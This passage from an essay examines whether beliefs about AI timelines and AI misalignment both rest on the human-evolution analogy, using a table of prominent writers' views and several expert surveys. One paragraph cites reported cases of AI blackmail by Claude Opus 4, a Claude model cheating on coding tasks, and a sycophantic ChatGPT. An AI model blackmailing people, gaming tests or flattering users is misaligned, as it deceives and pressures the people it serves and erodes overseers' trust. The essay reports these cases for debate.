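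None of these signs would be conclusive. Writers often illustrate a belief with a vivid example when they reached the belief in another way. People can also absorb a lesson from evolution and forget where they learned it, as Mowshowitz suspected Pope had done.

### Who cites evolution for what

The table covers writers who have argued for or against using evolution in this way. Most figures in its last column estimate the chance of catastrophe, not the chance that AI will have the wrong goals. These estimates come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks that took them from other lists. It cautions that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean anything from human extinction to a permanent loss of power. Cotra's view on timing comes from *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wilbin, 2026), an introduction to an interview with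 her. An empty cell means that the works cited here do not give the person's view, which may well appear elsewhere.

| Person | Evolution as evidence about timing | Evolution as evidence about goals | View on timing | View on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Rejects it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* | Yes, in *AGI Ruin* | Even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten | Over 95% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
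| Soares | Only for how suddenly AI will improve, in his 2022 essay on the sharp left turn | Yes, in the same essay | | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, in his 2025 book |
| Cotra | Yes, with 10% of the weight, in her 2020 report | | "A pretty good chance" of a transformed world by 2050, quoted by Wilbin | |
| Karnofsky | Yes, as an upper bound, in his essay on bounding | | About 50% by 2060, in the same essay | 50% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
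| Christiano | | Calls it a weak analogy in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky | | 46% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Byrnes | Rejects it as a model of how people will build AGI, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* | Prefers to compare training with learning in one lifetime, in the same post | Plausibly within ten years of someone working out the brain's learning algorithm, in his post on the lifetime anchor | Very difficult inner alignment problems, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* |
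| Pope | | Rejects it in his 2022 essay | | More hopeful than Yudkowsky, according to a reader's summary of his reply to an interview |
| Shulman | Yes, with doubts about luck, in his 2012 paper with Bostrom | | | |
| Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | Erdil alone would raise the evolution anchor up to a millionfold, according to Ahuja and Schmidt | Reject it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | | Testing and correction can make AI safe, in the same essay |

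The table lists nobody who uses evolution both to estimate when AI will arrive and to predict its goals. Cotra, Karnofsky and Shulman use it to estimate timing, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to predict goals. The table has no entry on goals for Cotra, Karnofsky or Shulman, so any of them could be an exception, but nobody else could.

Two people, Soares and Yudkowsky, qualify under a looser count that includes beliefs about how suddenly AI's abilities will grow. Both use human prehistory as evidence that this growth will be sudden and that AI's goals will go wrong. Sudden growth affects how much warning people will get, but not which year AI will arrive.

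Rejecting the analogy does not seem to determine how worried someone is. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of AI development but still expects very difficult alignment problems. Christiano calls the analogy weak, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe is close to Karnofsky's. Pope rejects it, as do Barnett and his colleagues, and they are all much more hopeful. The table covers only a few prominent writers, so it can't show how common any combination of views is among people who hold either belief.

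### Yudkowsky's two uses of evolution

Yudkowsky is the clearest mixed case. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that one thing can provide a base rate (how often something happens in comparable cases) for another only if the two are "sufficiently similar". He thought that people building AGI and evolution producing a brain were too different for this.

Yudkowsky also rejected a version of the argument from problem difficulty, in which an imaginary Moravec says that evolution is stupid and still produced a brain that does about 10 trillion operations per second, so people with that much computing power should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

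But the following year, in *AGI Ruin*, he relied on human evolution in his argument about goals. Although the two positions can be consistent, they suggest that his two beliefs have different sources, because his expectation of early AI cannot come from a calculation that he thinks makes people "stupider" the more attention they give it.

His own history supports the same conclusion. In 1999, as a teenager, he forecast that AI would surpass humanity around 2020, and he now counts this among the failed forecasts inspired by biology. He gave up the biological method but still expected AI earlier than Cotra did. His best-known essays on evolution and human goals date from 2007, eight years after the forecast, though publication dates are only a rough guide to when someone formed a belief.

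### What surveys have asked

People who do not write about AI could still get both beliefs from evolution, by learning about timelines from Cotra and about goals from Yudkowsky. The closest evidence is an October 2022 survey in which Clarke and McCaffary asked users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They received 91 responses and published the results in 2023.

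According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the biological anchors report was the second most cited source, after people's own judgement. More exactly, the second most common answer was Cotra herself, whom respondents named at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky.

This is good evidence that Cotra's forecast influenced many people in these communities. It is much weaker evidence that the evolution analogy did, since the evolution anchor had only 10% of the weight in her forecast and removing it hardly changes the median. Clarke and McCaffary did not ask people why they deferred to anyone, or anything about misalignment. Opinion has also changed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says that later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to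 fail.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking for reasons. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Field wrote these by using a language model to extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then choosing the top nine. None of the nine statements mentions evolution. This may only be because the interviewees were explaining why they were not worried, so they had little reason to mention an argument for worry.

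Respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field writes that people in the second cluster see future AI systems as more like species than tools, but no question tested where they got that idea. The averages below, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show where the professional groups differed.

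| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were more inclined than the others to think both that AGI is near enough to matter and that it is dangerous. They differed much less from the others on whether AI will develop drives of its own, the statement closest to the argument from human evolution. But they made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people at most. Field also asked when people wanted AGI to be built, not when they expected it, so the correlation Field reports between timelines and concern about risk is little evidence of whether the two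 expectations are correlated.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* does cover both expectations. The organisers of a 2026 meeting for people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) collected answers from 59 attendees that February. The median year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing was 2033, where AGI means AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

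The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk. Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so someone whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would, on average, give a risk about 6 points higher. With only 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the data do not quite rule out that the two answers are unrelated.

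Even a real correlation would not show that people hold both beliefs because of evolution. If AGI comes earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which it could cause a catastrophe and less time to prepare, so the two answers should be related even among people who agree completely about AI's goals. The question about catastrophe also covers every kind, including people using AI to seize power, a scenario that 73% of respondents thought deserved more resources.

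The relationship may also be stronger in a wider group than among the attendees, because people who think AGI is far away, or who are not worried about it, rarely go to such a meeting. A correlation is usually weaker in a group whose answers vary little, and half of the attendees gave years between 2031 and 2036. A commenter pointed out that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

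The organisers published some of the respondents' comments on these two questions, and none mentions evolution. One respondent expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence and could not see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable. Several others said they would give earlier dates if the definition of AGI left out physical work. These comments are only a selection, but they show that people can explain both beliefs without mentioning evolution.

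### Progress in AI as another explanation

Both beliefs can also come from watching AI itself, and the 2023 survey gives some support for this in the case of timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than a similar group had fourteen months earlier, depending on the question's wording. The evidence about evolution changed much less in those months than AI did. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI.

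In both surveys, a majority of researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. So their timelines moved by decades without an obvious change in their view of the risk. This is some evidence against the idea that both beliefs depend on one premise, although a 5% threshold is too coarse to reveal a moderate rise in concern.

Observing AI can also lead people to expect it to have the wrong goals. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think fit their theory, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, and an extremely sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human and that the harmful ones are rare. Someone who had never heard of the evolution analogy could take either side in this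 dispute.

This explanation does not fit everyone. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares were making their arguments about alignment well before language models existed, so their worry cannot have begun with how those models behave. The evolution analogy may well have contributed to it. Someone who became interested in AI after ChatGPT's release is more likely to have formed both beliefs from the technology.

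Nobody appears to have tested whether evolution is a common source of the two beliefs, but a version of Field's experiment could. Field randomly assigned participants one of four readings, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and measured their agreement with the nine statements before and after. A test of the analogy would need a reading with the argument that training does not produce minds in the way natural selection did, and questions about when participants expect AI to arrive and how likely they think it is to have unintended goals. If both beliefs rest on the analogy, participants who read that argument should give later dates and lower risks. The experiment would need many more people than Field's, in which only 87 participants got past the reading, about 22 per text, and none of the texts had a clear effect.
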